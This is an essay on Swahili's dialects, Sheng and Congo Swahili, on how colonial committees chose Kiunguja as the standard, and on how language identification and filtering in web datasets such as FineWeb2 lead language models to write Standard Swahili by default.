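# Whose dialect becomes the model's norm in low-resource language datasets

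## Swahili's varieties and how a language model learns to talk

Swahili, or Kiswahili, is a language of East and Central Africa in the Bantu family, which has some 450 to 600 languages. More than 100 million people speak it, according to Marten, Gibson and Poeta's *Emerging dialect areas of Swahili*, and most of them learned another language first. Schools and dictionaries use Standard Swahili, and other varieties differ from it in grammar, vocabulary and sound. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns Swahili from text, so the Swahili it writes depends partly on which varieties people wrote down and which of those texts it was trained on.

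Linguists have recorded requests in several varieties of Swahili. "Come here!" in Standard Swahili is *Njoo hapa!* A speaker of Sheng, a Nairobi variety that mixes Swahili with English and other Kenyan languages, might ask a friend *Si unimwitie?*, "Why don't you call him for me?" *Morphosyntactic retention and innovation in Sheng* (Gibson, Githiora and colleagues, 2024) uses that sentence to show that a Sheng verb can carry two object markers, here *ni-* for "me" and *mw-* for "him" or "her", where Standard Swahili allows one. In Kivu, the region around Goma and Bukavu in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, a person who needs a taxi says *Niko na taka enda ku aéroport, ni ngapi?*, "I would like to go to the airport. How much is it?" *Analyzing Ways of Speaking Kivu Swahili* (Bose, 2019) compares this with *Nataka elekeya airport. Unalipisha ngapi?*, which a Kivu speaker trying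 to sound less Congolese said to a driver in Nairobi.

People type requests like these into chatbots, and each reply has to be in a particular variety of Swahili. All three people would probably get Standard Swahili back. The man in Nairobi had a reason to adjust his Swahili, since the driver might not have understood him otherwise. If a chatbot always replies in Standard Swahili, its user has to make the same adjustment.

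### Who speaks Swahili, and which Swahili

Only a small share of Swahili speakers have it as a first language. Estimates of their number range from about two million to about fifteen million, and a firmer figure would require deciding which places count. The old coastal communities clearly do, but Swahili has also become a mother tongue far inland. *Bukavu Swahili* (Goyvaerts) puts the number of first-language speakers in and around the Congolese city of Bukavu at about 900,000. *Folkinguists' Perceptions and Attitudes towards Kenyan Varieties of Swahili* (Githinji and Njoroge, 2016) describes Kenya's native speakers as a minority with little political or economic weight. Most Kenyans away from the coast learn Standard Swahili at school and use the language with people of other ethnic groups.

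The Swahili coast has always had several dialects. Miehe (2019), in *Swahili and Its Speakers 2020*, traces the language to several towns, from Kilwa in the south to Lamu and Barawa in the north, and thinks this may help explain why the northern dialects are still distinct. Most scholars count about fifteen coastal dialects between southern Somalia and the Comoro Islands, including Kiamu in Lamu, Kimvita in Mombasa, Kimrima on the Tanzanian mainland and Kiunguja in Zanzibar. But Githinji and Njoroge mention a 1977 list of twenty, whose compiler deliberately left out Kiunguja, the dialect that underlies the standard.

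Swahili's dialects differ in both vocabulary and grammar. SIL International, a faith-based organisation that catalogues the world's languages, measures how much vocabulary they share, and students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison reproduce its figures in *Swahili Dialects*, an online textbook chapter. Kimvita shares 86% of its vocabulary with Kiamu and 79% with Kimrima, while Bajuni, a northern dialect, shares only 72% with Kimrima. Even Zanzibar has more than one dialect. In *Variation in Kimakunduchi and Standard Swahili*, Furumoto and Gibson (2022) find that the verb grammar of Kimakunduchi, the dialect of the island's south-east, differs from that of the standard.

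Congo Swahili is a collective name for the Swahili varieties of the eastern DR Congo. They have their own language code, swc, which matters when software sorts text by language. Gaudioso, reviewing a collection of Congolese proverbs, lists four varieties: Kivu, Bunia (or Ituri), Kisangani and Lubumbashi (or Katanga). Kivu Swahili alone has more than eight million speakers. French and Lingala, the language of Kinshasa and the army, supply much of the vocabulary. The most noticeable mark is the prefix *ba-* where Standard Swahili has *wa-*, so "children" is *batoto* rather than *watoto*. Bose found that Kivu speakers who want to sound Tanzanian use the *wa-* forms but keep their other habits, such as the ending *-ak-* for repeated actions. The grammar differs from that of Standard Swahili but is no less intricate. Examples in *The noun classes and concord of Congo Copperbelt Swahili* repeat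 the noun's prefix on the words that go with it, as Bantu languages generally do, so "many children" is *batoto bamingi*.

Upcountry Kenyan Swahili is spoken by Kenyans away from the coast and is influenced by their first languages. "I was at the shop" is *nilikuwa kwa duka* where Standard Swahili has *nilikuwa dukani*, and "come here" is *kuja hapa*. Ugandan Swahili differs more from the standard. Standard Swahili builds negation into the verb, so "she is not cooking" is one word, *hapiki*. Speakers in Uganda say *ye hapana pika*, with a separate word for "not" and a bare verb. Nsereko, Masengo and Asiimwe (2025), in *Verbal Inflectional Morphology in 'Ugandan Swahili'*, recorded this among ten people in five towns, none of whom had studied Swahili formally or lived in Kenya or Tanzania. The sample is small, but the pattern appears in all the negative forms they describe.

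Sheng began in the Eastlands estates of Nairobi, a poor, multi-ethnic part of the city, in the 1930s or the 1950s, depending on the account. It has since spread to other towns, the countryside and older speakers, and the newspaper *The Nairobian* has carried a weekly column in it since 2013. Gibson and colleagues argue against the common view that Sheng is simplified Swahili. Their examples include *kasimu*, "little phone", which has a diminutive prefix, *ka-*, that Standard Swahili lost but Gikuyu and other neighbouring languages kept. They accept that the common view is partly right, because Sheng has reduced its system of noun agreement.

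Marten and colleagues conclude from fieldwork at eight places in Kenya and Tanzania that Swahili is now forming four broad dialect areas: the Kenyan mainland, the Tanzanian mainland, the coast, and a western area. Nairobi and Dar es Salaam do not fit this pattern.

### Dialect, register and the standard

A *variety* is any recognisable form of a language. The word is neutral, so one can call Ugandan Swahili a variety without deciding whether it is a dialect or a stage in learning Swahili, which is still an open question. A *dialect* is a variety tied to a place or a group of speakers, as Kimvita is to Mombasa. A *register* is a way of speaking tied to a situation, such as a sermon, a news bulletin or a chat between friends. Linguists are not strict about these terms. Bose uses "ethnic registers" for speech in Kivu that marks a person's ethnic group, which by these definitions would be closer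 to dialects.

Dialect and register are separate. A Zanzibari haggling over fish speaks casually in Kiunguja, however close Kiunguja may be to textbook Swahili, and a Congolese scholar can be formal in Congo Swahili. *Politeness in Kisangani Swahili* (Nassenstein 2018), a study of the Swahili of a large city in the north-east of the Congo, has an abstract in Congo Swahili after the English one. The Congo Swahili abstract discusses linguistic theory in a formal register, and it is full of French words and *ba-* prefixes. It also calls the Swahili of Tanzania *Swahili safi*, "clean Swahili".

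In practice the two axes are related. Bose reproduces a document on farmers' associations and political parties from the archive of a member of parliament in North Kivu. Its writer changed the Kivu form *bikundi*, "groups", to the standard *vikundi* and standardised other prefixes too, but kept French phrases such as *alliance stratégique*. Writing formally brought the text partway to the coastal standard. A collection of official documents from Kivu would therefore look more standard than Kivu Swahili generally is, even if whoever gathered it had no interest in dialect.

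Sheng is hard to classify as either a dialect or a register. It started as the speech of particular neighbourhoods, like a dialect, but many Kenyans now switch in and out of it depending on whom they are with, like a register. Gibson and colleagues therefore call it a "stylect", a variety that people use partly to show who they are.

A *standard language* is a variety that some authority has selected, written down in dictionaries and grammars, and had schools teach as correct. Standard Swahili (*Kiswahili sanifu*) is based on Kiunguja, which a conference in Mombasa chose in 1928. The standard differs from what people on the coast speak at home. Githinji and Njoroge report that coastal pupils, native speakers of Swahili, usually do badly in Kenya's national Swahili examinations, which are entirely written.

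*Standard language ideology* is the belief that the standard is the correct form of a language and that other varieties are errors. The sociolinguists James and Lesley Milroy developed the idea in *Authority in Language* (1985). They argue that standardising a language means suppressing optional variation, so that where speakers had two ways to say something, one comes to be considered right and the other wrong.

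People can use a standard without believing any of this. A guide at the volcano observatory in Goma told Bose that his bosses send him out with Tanzanian tourists because he can speak something near their Swahili, which is a matter of convenience. The belief itself appears elsewhere. Wikipedia's *Congo Swahili* records a saying that Swahili is born in Zanzibar, falls ill in Kenya, dies in Uganda and ends up in a Congolese grave. Momanyi, in *The Effects of 'Sheng' in the Teaching of Kiswahili in Kenyan Schools*, reports that scholars and educationists think the spread of Sheng harms pupils, arguing that other international languages did not become sophisticated by breaking their grammar. Even the careful Ugandan study has to consider whether its subject is a variety or simply "wrong Swahili". The harm to pupils could be real, since Kenyan schools examine in the standard, but that would not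 mean Sheng is defective.

The best figures on the belief come from Kenya. In a questionnaire, Githinji and Njoroge asked 114 students at Kenyatta University's Nairobi and Mombasa campuses to rate the Swahili of the country's eight regions from 1 to 5. For correctness, the coast scored highest at 4.45, followed by Nairobi at 2.98, and Nyanza, around Lake Victoria, came last at 1.97. When asked whose Swahili was most like their own, the students put Nairobi first at 3.25, the neighbouring Central region second at 3.24 and the coast third at 3.15. The researchers take this to mean that Kenyans admire coastal Swahili but do not identify with it. There is good evidence that they admire it, but the evidence that they do not identify with it is weaker, because only a tenth of a point separates Nairobi from the coast and only 54 to 71 students answered each question. The figures do show that the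 two judgements have little to do with each other, since the coast's lead of a point and a half on correctness disappears when students compare the regions' Swahili with their own.

### How a model comes by its Swahili

A language model starts with no Swahili and no rules of grammar. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers run a very large collection of text, called a corpus, through the model and make small changes to its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text from what came before. These changes lower a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. The penalty is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

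"Lots of water" is *maji mengi* in Standard Swahili and *maji mingi* in Sheng. Each *maji mengi* in the corpus makes the model a little more likely to predict *mengi* after *maji*, and each *maji mingi* makes it a little more likely to predict *mingi*. Nobody tells the model which form is correct. It also learns from the surrounding text, so if *mingi* appears mostly in song lyrics and *mengi* mostly in news reports, it can learn that pattern too. The model therefore learns registers and dialects together, in whatever mixture the corpus contains.

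After pretraining, a model does little more than continue text. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, because web pages often contain such lists. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. Developers collect example requests with good answers, written by people or another model, and train the model to predict the answers. They also collect preference judgements, in which a person or a second model picks the better of two answers the model wrote to the same request. Further training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The model's tone comes largely from post-training, as do habits such as apologising or declining to help.

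Swahili can get in, or be left out, at each of these points. The example answers may be nearly all English, or Swahili translated from English. A judge who thinks *maji mingi* is a mistake will tend to pick the answer without it, and if enough judges do the same, the model will learn to favor one supposedly correct Swahili, even though no one wrote that rule down. The result is the model's *default variety*, the one it writes in when the prompt doesn't ask for another. A model that defaults to Standard Swahili may still be able to write Sheng on request, well or badly.

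Researchers call a language *low-resource* when it has little digital text or speech for training. Swahili is low-resource despite its 100 million speakers, while Dutch has about a quarter as many speakers and far more text on the web. Much of the reason is that educated East Africans write in another language. English was Kenya's only official language until 2010, and when Githinji and Njoroge wrote in 2016, it was still the language of instruction and many government documents had no Swahili version. In Kivu, Bose notes, schools teach Standard Swahili but few people learn to write it with confidence. Part of the older literature is in Arabic script, and Miehe warns that much of it still needs editing while the number of experts shrinks. Even less material is available for the non-standard varieties. According to Gibson and colleagues, there was no published corpus of Sheng as of 2024.

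Together, these facts suggest how one dialect becomes a model's default. Missionaries and colonial officials chose one dialect as the standard. People who write Swahili mostly aim at that standard, so datasets favour it, and a model trained on them writes it by default. Along with the standard, the model learns a way of being polite, a set of values and a sense of which requests to turn down.

Any of these links can fail on its own. In much of Kenya, most people don't speak the official standard, so a dataset drawn from their messages and posts may not match the dictionary. A model trained mostly on Standard Swahili may still reply in Sheng to a user who writes in it. The last link is the most doubtful, because a model that writes perfect *Kiswahili sanifu* could have learned its manners and refusals from English examples in post-training, in which case changing its dialect wouldn't affect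 them.

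## How one dialect of Swahili became the standard

Linguist Einar Haugen's 1966 article *Dialect, Language, Nation* divides the making of a standard language into four steps: selection, codification, elaboration and acceptance. The steps overlap, and for Swahili they took more than a century, but they help separate decisions that different people made for different reasons. Missionaries and colonial officials controlled most of the selection and codification. Elaboration and acceptance depended much more on East African writers, teachers and politicians, some of whom were campaigning against the governments that had set up the standard.

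### Selection: Mombasa or Zanzibar

Selection means choosing one variety, or a mixture of several, as the basis of the standard. The first missionaries to study Swahili closely preferred the dialect spoken near their own mission. Johann Ludwig Krapf, a German working for the British Church Missionary Society, arrived in 1844 and settled outside Mombasa. He considered Kimvita, the Mombasa dialect, "the best and most original" (Robinson 2024, *History of the Standard Swahili Language*). Swahili poets, letter-writers and lawyers mostly used Arabic script, but Krapf wrote the language in Latin letters, and later European linguists followed his example. His dictionary came out in 1882.

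The Universities' Mission to Central Africa, an Anglican society, moved to Zanzibar in 1864 because disease and violence had ended its first mission, far inland in the Shiré valley. The sultan tolerated the missionaries on the understanding that they would not preach to his Muslim subjects. They filled their school instead with people whom naval patrols had taken off slave ships. These pupils came from all over east-central Africa and spoke many languages. One recalled learning to understand the others' Swahili and added, "now I have forgotten my own language".

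The pupils helped to shape the Swahili they were learning. A missionary would work through a Bible passage with a Zanzibari scholar and print a draft on the mission's press. He would then read the draft with a class, note what the pupils misunderstood, and print a corrected version. Edward Steere, who led much of this work, said he owed the best of his knowledge of African languages to Muhammad bin Khamis, a Zanzibari with whom he spent his Saturday mornings. According to Robinson's *A Language for the World* (2022), Owen Makanyassa, a former slave, worked in the printing office for at least twenty-five years and ran it between European managers. The mission's Swahili New Testament (1883) was an early example of the Bible translations that now serve as training data. Steere's *A Handbook of the Swahili Language as Spoken at Zanzibar* (1870), which missionaries and officials used for decades,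 was more important for the standard.

German officials, who ruled the mainland opposite Zanzibar until the First World War, taught in Swahili in their schools and at first relied on Steere's books. By 1928 there were ten Swahili wordbooks in Latin script. All except Krapf's recorded Kiunguja, the Zanzibar dialect, Mdee notes in *Dictionaries and the Standardization of Spelling in Swahili* (1999). Mdee adds that planners often choose a variety that already has a grammar, a dictionary and published works. Kiunguja had all three. Kimvita and Kiamu, the dialect of Lamu, had more famous poetry, but officials who could read only Latin script would have found most of what they needed in Kiunguja.

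After the First World War, Britain governed Kenya, Uganda, Zanzibar and Tanganyika, the mainland of today's Tanzania. In October 1925, fifty people from the government and the missions met in Dar es Salaam to plan education in Tanganyika. A subcommittee resolved that the Zanzibar dialect, "with such modifications as may be required", should be the standard form of Swahili. It recommended Steere's grammar and the dictionaries of Arthur Madan, another member of the Universities' Mission, as the standard works.

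The subcommittee argued that the Zanzibar dialect was spreading over almost the whole of Tanganyika, Kenya and Zanzibar and into the Congo, whereas Kimvita had only a "confined and local use". Frederick Johnson, an education official in Tanganyika, also claimed that less educated people in Tanganyika and Zanzibar would have some trouble with books in Kimvita, while people in Mombasa and inland Kenya would have none with books in Kiunguja. If he was right, this was a good reason to choose Kiunguja, since the same print run would reach more people. Robinson leaves open whether he was right, and the conference was badly placed to find out because nobody from Kenya or Uganda attended.

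Two Africans attended the conference: Samuel Chiponde, an interpreter at the High Court, and Leslie Matola, a teacher at a government school. Both spoke in favour of a standard. They were the only African speakers, and both had belonged to the Universities' Mission, whose books the conference adopted. Chiponde had also sat on the mission's translation committee.

Many accounts, including Saavedra Casco's *Standard Swahili* (2007), date the choice to a second conference, held in Mombasa in 1928. Delegates there confirmed the 1925 decision, this time with Kenya and Uganda represented. Ronald Snoxall, later a secretary of the committee that oversaw the standard, remembered that Canon Crawford, of Krapf's old society, had to be helped from the room in tears.

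### Codification: spellings, dictionaries and approved books

Codification fixes the form of the chosen variety in spelling rules, a grammar and a dictionary. Swahili in Latin letters needed this because early wordbooks spelled the same word in several ways. For "morning", they had *assubui*, *assubukhi*, *usubuhi* and *subuhi* as well as today's *asubuhi*. Mdee traces some of these variants to the different Arabic dialects from which Swahili borrowed. Others came from compilers who spelled by ear, following the habits of their own languages. English visitors wrote *kuni* ("firewood") as *cooney*, and French visitors wrote *kouni*. The 1925 conference had already begun to rule on such cases, declaring *lakini* ("but") and *heshima* ("respect") standard, and *ilakini* and *hishima* nonstandard.

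The four governments gave the rest of the work to the Inter-Territorial Language Committee, which first met in April 1930. Its sixteen members, two officials and two others from each territory, were all Europeans. The 1925 conference had wanted African representatives on it, but the Committee did not invite its first three African members until 1939, and because of the war they could not attend a full meeting until 1946. The Committee had its headquarters in Dar es Salaam. Tanganyika's acting chief secretary had argued against Mombasa, saying Kimvita was too influential there.

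The Committee exercised control mainly through schoolbooks. The education directors of the four territories first judged a manuscript's content. Two of the Committee's four readers then judged it "from the point of view of language only", and if they were satisfied, the book could carry the Committee's imprimatur, a printed notice of approval. Publishers could bring out Swahili books without one, and the Committee could correct only the manuscripts sent to it, as Saavedra Casco notes. But a book adopted by education departments had a guaranteed sale, so anyone writing for schools had good reason to follow the readers' corrections.

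Examinations also promoted the standard, though unevenly. In 1928 the planners resolved that government examiners should refuse any other spelling after 1932, but in 1931 Kenya decided to let its examiners be flexible. The standard was also less well known than its planners might have hoped. In March 1932 a British army captain failed a Swahili examination in London and complained that nobody had tested him in "Standardized Ki-Swahili", and the head of the Civil Service Commission had to ask the Colonial Office what that was.

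A. B. Hellier, a clergyman, defended the Committee in its journal, the *Bulletin*. He insisted that nobody wanted to stop people using Kimvita, and wrote that the spellings the Committee rejected were "not so much forbidden as deprecated". That distinction can't have meant much to a pupil whose teacher marked by the approved books.

The Committee asked colonial officials and missionaries to collect words for its dictionaries. Johnson, now its secretary, sent a circular to the four education directors asking them to share out the letters of the alphabet among people who knew Swahili. Each collector was to write every word on its own slip of paper. Johnson told collectors to consult Africans freely, but he thought direct questions seldom got good answers, so he advised them "to set traps frequently" and note what people said when off their guard. The response was poor. By 1934 nothing had come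 in for A, B and about a dozen other sections of the alphabet, and Johnson took on those sections himself.

The Committee published a Swahili–Swahili dictionary in 1935 and, in 1939, Swahili–English and English–Swahili dictionaries that revised Madan's. Johnson had died in 1937, and while the governments argued over who should finish the work, an African clerk, Pedro Msaba, corrected proofs and wrote to the publisher. Zanzibar's education director reported this and, in the same letter, asked the press to hold the final proofs until the Committee could find "a competent person".

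Fifty years of codification did not produce one spelling for every Swahili word. Mdee counted the headwords with more than one form under the letter A, which is a small sample. They made up 13 per cent in Krapf's dictionary and 16 per cent in a German one of 1910. The share fell to 1 per cent in the Committee's 1935 dictionary but was back up to 10 per cent in its Swahili–English dictionary of 1939. Mdee thinks the variants returned because authors went on writing in Kimvita. Another possible explanation is that the Committee compiled the 1935 dictionary from scratch but based the later one on Madan's. The University of Dar es Salaam's standard dictionary of 1981 still has variants for 10 per cent of its headwords under A.

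### The objections of 1934

The Committee published some criticism of its work. Its *Bulletin* for January 1934 opened with the question of whether the Committee was "working on the right lines", and an anonymous officer in Kenya's education department answered that it was not. He wrote that Swahili would develop, but that the development had to come from its speakers. Instead, he wrote, Europeans were in the "somewhat ludicrous position" of teaching Swahili people their own language from books that hardly resembled it. He gave examples from approved books that he said might be grammatically correct but were "lifeless" and sometimes unintelligible.

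The same issue reprinted part of an article from *Al-Islah* ("The Reform"), a newspaper in Arabic and Swahili that the Muslim scholar Sheikh al-Amin Mazrui had founded in Mombasa. Mazrui objected to the Latin alphabet. He wrote that Europeans had imposed it "as if we did not have our own script". He argued that it changed how people pronounced Swahili, and that schools were penalising children who did not want to write in it.

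Gerald Broomfield, a priest of the Universities' Mission and a member of the Committee, replied to the Kenyan officer. He agreed that developing Swahili must be mainly the work of Africans. But he argued that new knowledge needed new words, and that although waiting for Africans to coin them might be ideal, "life is not long enough". He thought Kiunguja had to be the basis, and that the other main dialects would contribute to it over time. The Committee's job was to pick the more satisfactory forms and encourage their use everywhere.

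Broomfield had a point about vocabulary, because arithmetic teachers across four territories needed agreed terms. That doesn't explain why an all-European committee had to choose them, or why children had to give up a script. Mazrui was never invited to write for the *Bulletin* himself. Some Committee members came to share part of the criticism. When Snoxall retired from the Committee in 1952, he wrote that perhaps one dialect had inevitably been "abased and another exalted", and that the decision had seemed "tragically final" at the time.

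### Elaboration and acceptance

Elaboration means developing the standard for every use its speakers may need, from novels to law and chemistry. In 1935 the Committee began holding essay competitions, and in 1948 the four governments set up the East African Literature Bureau to publish books in East African languages. Up to 1953, 41 per cent of the books it published were in Swahili. By the end of 1952 the Bureau had printed about 916,000 copies under its own imprint but sold about 367,000.

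Much of this was public instruction. Over the Bureau's first eight years, across all its languages, books on health had the largest print runs, followed by history and biography, civics and morals, and education. Fiction came sixth. Europeans wrote 59 of the 75 titles it issued in 1956–57. Much of the new printed literature was therefore written in the style of official advice, alongside the scripture and schoolbooks that the missions had already produced.

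Shaaban Robert, a clerk in the colonial administration from near Tanga on the mainland coast, won the Committee's essay prize in 1936 and became the most admired author in Standard Swahili. The Bureau sold his novel *Kusadikika*, about a dictatorial state in the sky, which the Kenyan scholar Ireri Mbaabu reads as an allegory of colonial rule. By November 1961 Robert chaired the Committee. In a lecture in Uganda that month, he argued that a common language had more power to unite East Africans than religion or politics, according to *The Swahili Language between Nation and Region* (2025).

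Acceptance is the step at which a community takes up the standard as its own. Some Africans did so early. Erica Fiah, a Ugandan who published the newspaper *Kwetu* ("Our Home") in Dar es Salaam from 1937, urged his correspondents to buy the Committee's dictionaries and refused letters whose spelling did not follow the standard. When the 1939 dictionaries gave a different word for "sir", he adopted it, and his readers began using it to address their letters. He also insisted that Africans could not leave Swahili to Europeans, and he pointed his readers to the page of the 1935 dictionary where Johnson's preface invited corrections.

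In Tanganyika, acceptance came through the independence movement. Julius Nyerere, who led the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU) from its founding in 1954, said he had needed an interpreter only two or three times on his speaking tours. This is evidence that people understood spoken Swahili, but the Swahili they understood may not have been close to the standard. Only about 16 per cent of the population could read Swahili at independence in 1961. Schools and literacy classes then spread the written form. In 1967 the government made Swahili the language of all primary schooling, and between 1972 and 1975 some 5.2 million adults enrolled in literacy courses. Nyerere, by then president, also translated Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, and his biographer describes queues outside the bookshops.

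Tanzania's government decided in 1967 to create a National Swahili Council (BAKITA, its Swahili initials) to promote the language and its correct use. BAKITA started with one room and three staff, and in 1972 it launched a radio programme on Swahili usage. The minister responsible for it said in 1970 that colonialism had tried to make people believe that the greatest scholars of Swahili were Europeans. Tanzania put its own scholars in charge but kept the Kiunguja-based standard and the Latin alphabet.

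Kenya gave English a larger role than Tanzania did. In 1935 its colonial government proposed closing the Committee once the dictionaries were finished. In 1952 officials in London told the East African governors that English should become the common language, partly to strengthen the "British connection", and in 1954 Kenya's legislature also favoured English. After independence a government commission recommended teaching English from the first day of primary school. Kenyan leaders praised Swahili, but when the *East African Standard* printed its provincial news in Swahili in 1970, politicians complained that they wanted their items in English "so that everybody can read them". Swahili became the national language, and the 2010 constitution made it an official one, but parliament still debates mainly in English. Kenyan schools teach standard Swahili, but their pupils have fewer occasions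 to use it than Tanzanians do.

The Committee also had no authority outside British East Africa. In the Belgian Congo, teachers wrote their own grammars. Saavedra Casco describes one by G. Kajiga, published in Kinshasa in 1967, that sorts nouns into six classes instead of the eighteen usual in East African manuals. He also lists everyday words that differ, including the days of the week. Saturday is *siku ya posho* ("ration day") in Congo Swahili and *Jumamosi* in Standard Swahili.

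### Who made the standard?

One account treats Standard Swahili as a colonial imposition. The Mozilla Foundation, which runs Common Voice, a collection of donated speech recordings, adopted this view after consulting Swahili linguists in late 2021. It says colonial authorities owned the standardisation process entirely, "without the involvement of native speakers". It adds that Europeans wrote and reviewed the textbooks, and that the more they standardised the language, the further it moved from the Kiunguja people spoke. The foundation also cites the poet Mohammed Ghassani's criticism of the choice of Kiunguja, and says many Swahili writers and academics share his view.

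Robinson starts the history of standard Swahili in 1864 rather than the 1920s, which brings in many more people. Formerly enslaved pupils tested translations, African students edited the mission's magazine, clerks saw the dictionaries through to publication, and Robert and Fiah adopted the standard for purposes the Committee had not planned. In Robinson's account, standardisation was not simply imposed from above or built from below, and nobody fully controlled it.

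The Mozilla Foundation says the Committee chose Kiunguja in 1930, but Robinson shows from the records of the 1925 conference that the choice came five years before the Committee first met. The date matters because the Committee was all European in 1930, whereas two Africans spoke at the 1925 conference and Chiponde sat on the subcommittee that wrote the resolution. Mdee notes that people remember the subcommittee as the Chiponda Committee.

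They also differ over who took part, though less than it seems. Robinson writes mostly about Africans, and the Mozilla Foundation about native speakers of Swahili. Chiponde was a Yao by birth, and most of the mission's pupils had mother tongues other than Swahili. Some native speakers did take part, such as Muhammad bin Khamis and the other Zanzibaris who taught Steere, so "without the involvement" is too strong. But they only supplied knowledge, with no vote on which dialect to choose or which books to approve. Robinson's own evidence shows this most clearly, in the advice to set traps for African informants and in the letter about Msaba's proofs. The charge of imposition is therefore strongest for 1925 to 1946, especially for Mombasa, whose dialect lost at a conference with no Kenyan delegates.

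Both accounts draw on the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, whose *Decolonising the Mind* argues that colonial languages taught Africans to despise their own. The Mozilla Foundation applies this argument to Standard Swahili. But Ngũgĩ mainly opposed the imposition of European languages, and Robinson points out that he has championed Swahili and welcomed translations of his novels into it. Mbaabu takes a similar view, arguing that the standard came out of colonial rule, as the civil service did, and that East Africans can keep a useful institution without admiring its origins. This is a good argument for keeping a standard, but it doesn't show that the one they inherited treats all Swahili speakers fairly.

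### What the standard displaced

Arabic script lost the most ground as Swahili was standardized. The oldest surviving Swahili manuscripts date from the seventeenth century, and scholars think the written tradition is older. Europeans argued that Latin letters suited Swahili's sounds better and were easier to typeset, and that Arabic script carried the influence of Islam. The German administration also insisted on Latin letters. Some people on the coast kept writing in Arabic script, but schools no longer rewarded them for it, and children who learned only Latin letters could not read the older manuscripts.

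Kimvita and Kiamu lost official standing. Mdee writes that choosing Kiunguja implied confining Kimvita to speech and informal use. Poets nevertheless kept using dialect words, as in Ahmed Nassir's *Malenga wa Mvita* and Abdilatif Abdalla's *Sauti ya Dhiki*, both of which schools have taught as literature. From the 1960s to the 1990s, writers argued over whether Swahili poetry should keep the classical forms and dialects or move to free verse in the standard. The northern dialects kept much of their literary prestige but lost their place in ordinary printed prose.

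The loss of confidence is harder to establish. *Linguistic insecurity* is a speaker's poor opinion of their own variety, which may come from comparing it with a form they believe to be correct. The Mozilla Foundation holds that promoting the standard in schools produced this insecurity. In their 1977 history of Swahili, Shihabuddin Chiraghdin and Mathias Mnyampala describe how schools told native speakers that their language was wrong. Coastal pupils' poor examination results fit that description. But the Kenyan students Githinji and Njoroge surveyed rated coastal Swahili the most correct in the country, so coastal speakers may hear other Kenyans praise their Swahili while schools mark it down.

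Some speakers resisted the standard spellings. Mdee lists examples such as *asili* ("origin") and *sheria* ("law"), which were foreign to people whose Swahili stayed closer to Arabic. These speakers kept using *asli* and *sharia*.

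## How text becomes a Swahili dataset

Developers who need Swahili text for a language model mostly take it from the web. They download pages, use software to identify each page's language, discard pages that look like junk, remove duplicates and train on the rest. This process favors Standard Swahili even if developers make no choice about dialect, because much of the software scores new pages by their similarity to previously collected text, most of which is in Standard Swahili.

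Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2, a collection of five billion web documents in more than 1,000 languages other than English. They tested their settings on nine languages, including Swahili. The final Swahili set has 1,206,300 documents and about 570 million words, and the Dutch set has about 130 times as many words.

### What there is to collect

Swahili newspapers, broadcasters, ministries and schools publish in the standard of the approved schoolbooks or something close to it.

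Religious translations also make up a large part of the written record. The aid organisation Translators without Borders gathered Swahili text from public sources for a translation system, and its largest source was JW300, a set of translations that draws on Jehovah's Witness publications. *Congolese Swahili Machine Translation for Humanitarian Response* (Öktem, DeLuca and colleagues, 2021) lists 955,776 JW300 sentences in "coastal" Swahili, its term for the Swahili of Tanzania and Kenya, compared with 614,642 from news sites and 151,756 from Wikipedia. The organisation was looking mainly for sentences that already had a translation, which favours scripture, so the web as a whole is probably less religious than this.

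For Congo Swahili, they had far less choice. JW300 supplied 576,110 of their 608,755 sentences (95%), and they found no other large open source. A model trained on this collection would mostly reproduce the Congo Swahili of religious tracts. Many small languages have a similarly narrow range of sources. In 70% of the language-and-script pairs in FineWeb2, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

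Colloquial Kenyan Swahili and Sheng appear mainly in social media posts, comments and song lyrics. Private messages never reach a web crawler, and public posts are getting harder to use. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) lists JW300 and a set of Twitter posts among the datasets that researchers may no longer use, and describes a wider trend of owners withdrawing permission. Losing JW300 hardly matters for Standard Swahili, but it removes most of the openly available Congo Swahili.

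### Deciding what counts as Swahili

Penedo and colleagues took their pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, using 96 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. They first set aside every page that a program scored at 0.65 or higher for English, about 40% of the total. This step could remove a Nairobi blog post from the Swahili collection if the post switches between Sheng and English. A model that also trains on English web text might still learn from the post, but it would treat the post as English.

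A second program, GlotLID, then gave each remaining page a language label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It had learned from labelled examples which short strings of letters are typical of each of about 1,900 languages. In *GlotLID* (2023), Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, who built the program, list closely related languages and wrong labels in the training text among their main difficulties. They also mention macrolanguages, which are groups of related languages that share one code.

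Swahili is a macrolanguage whose code, *swa*, covers two members, *swh* for "Swahili (individual language)" and *swc* for Congo Swahili. The standard and all varieties outside the Congo, from Kimvita to upcountry Kenyan Swahili, share the code *swh*, and Sheng has no code of its own. Datasets use the codes inconsistently. Detect Language's *Congo Swahili Language* describes a commercial service that returns the general code *sw* for Congo Swahili, so its customers cannot tell it apart from other Swahili. Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Corpus Information for Swahili [swa] Tanzania* files its web text under the macrolanguage code *swa* but gives Tanzania as the country.

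If a labelling program has no *swc* label, it will tend to put Congo Swahili under the nearest language it has a label for, probably with a low score. If it has the label, Congo Swahili goes into a separate collection, which helps only if someone trains a model on it. The 80 largest languages in FineWeb2 include *swh* but not Congo Swahili.

Small collections are also hard to keep clean. Penedo and colleagues give a formula for the share of pages under a label that really are in that language:

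precision = (*x* × recall) / (*x* × recall + (1 − *x*) × *f*)

Here *x* is the language's share of all web pages, recall is the proportion of its pages that the program finds, and *f* is the proportion of other pages that the program wrongly labels as that language. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is in Congo Swahili, and that the program finds 90% of those pages but also labels 0.1% of all other pages as Congo Swahili. Precision is then about 8%, so about eleven in twelve pages with that label would be in some other language.

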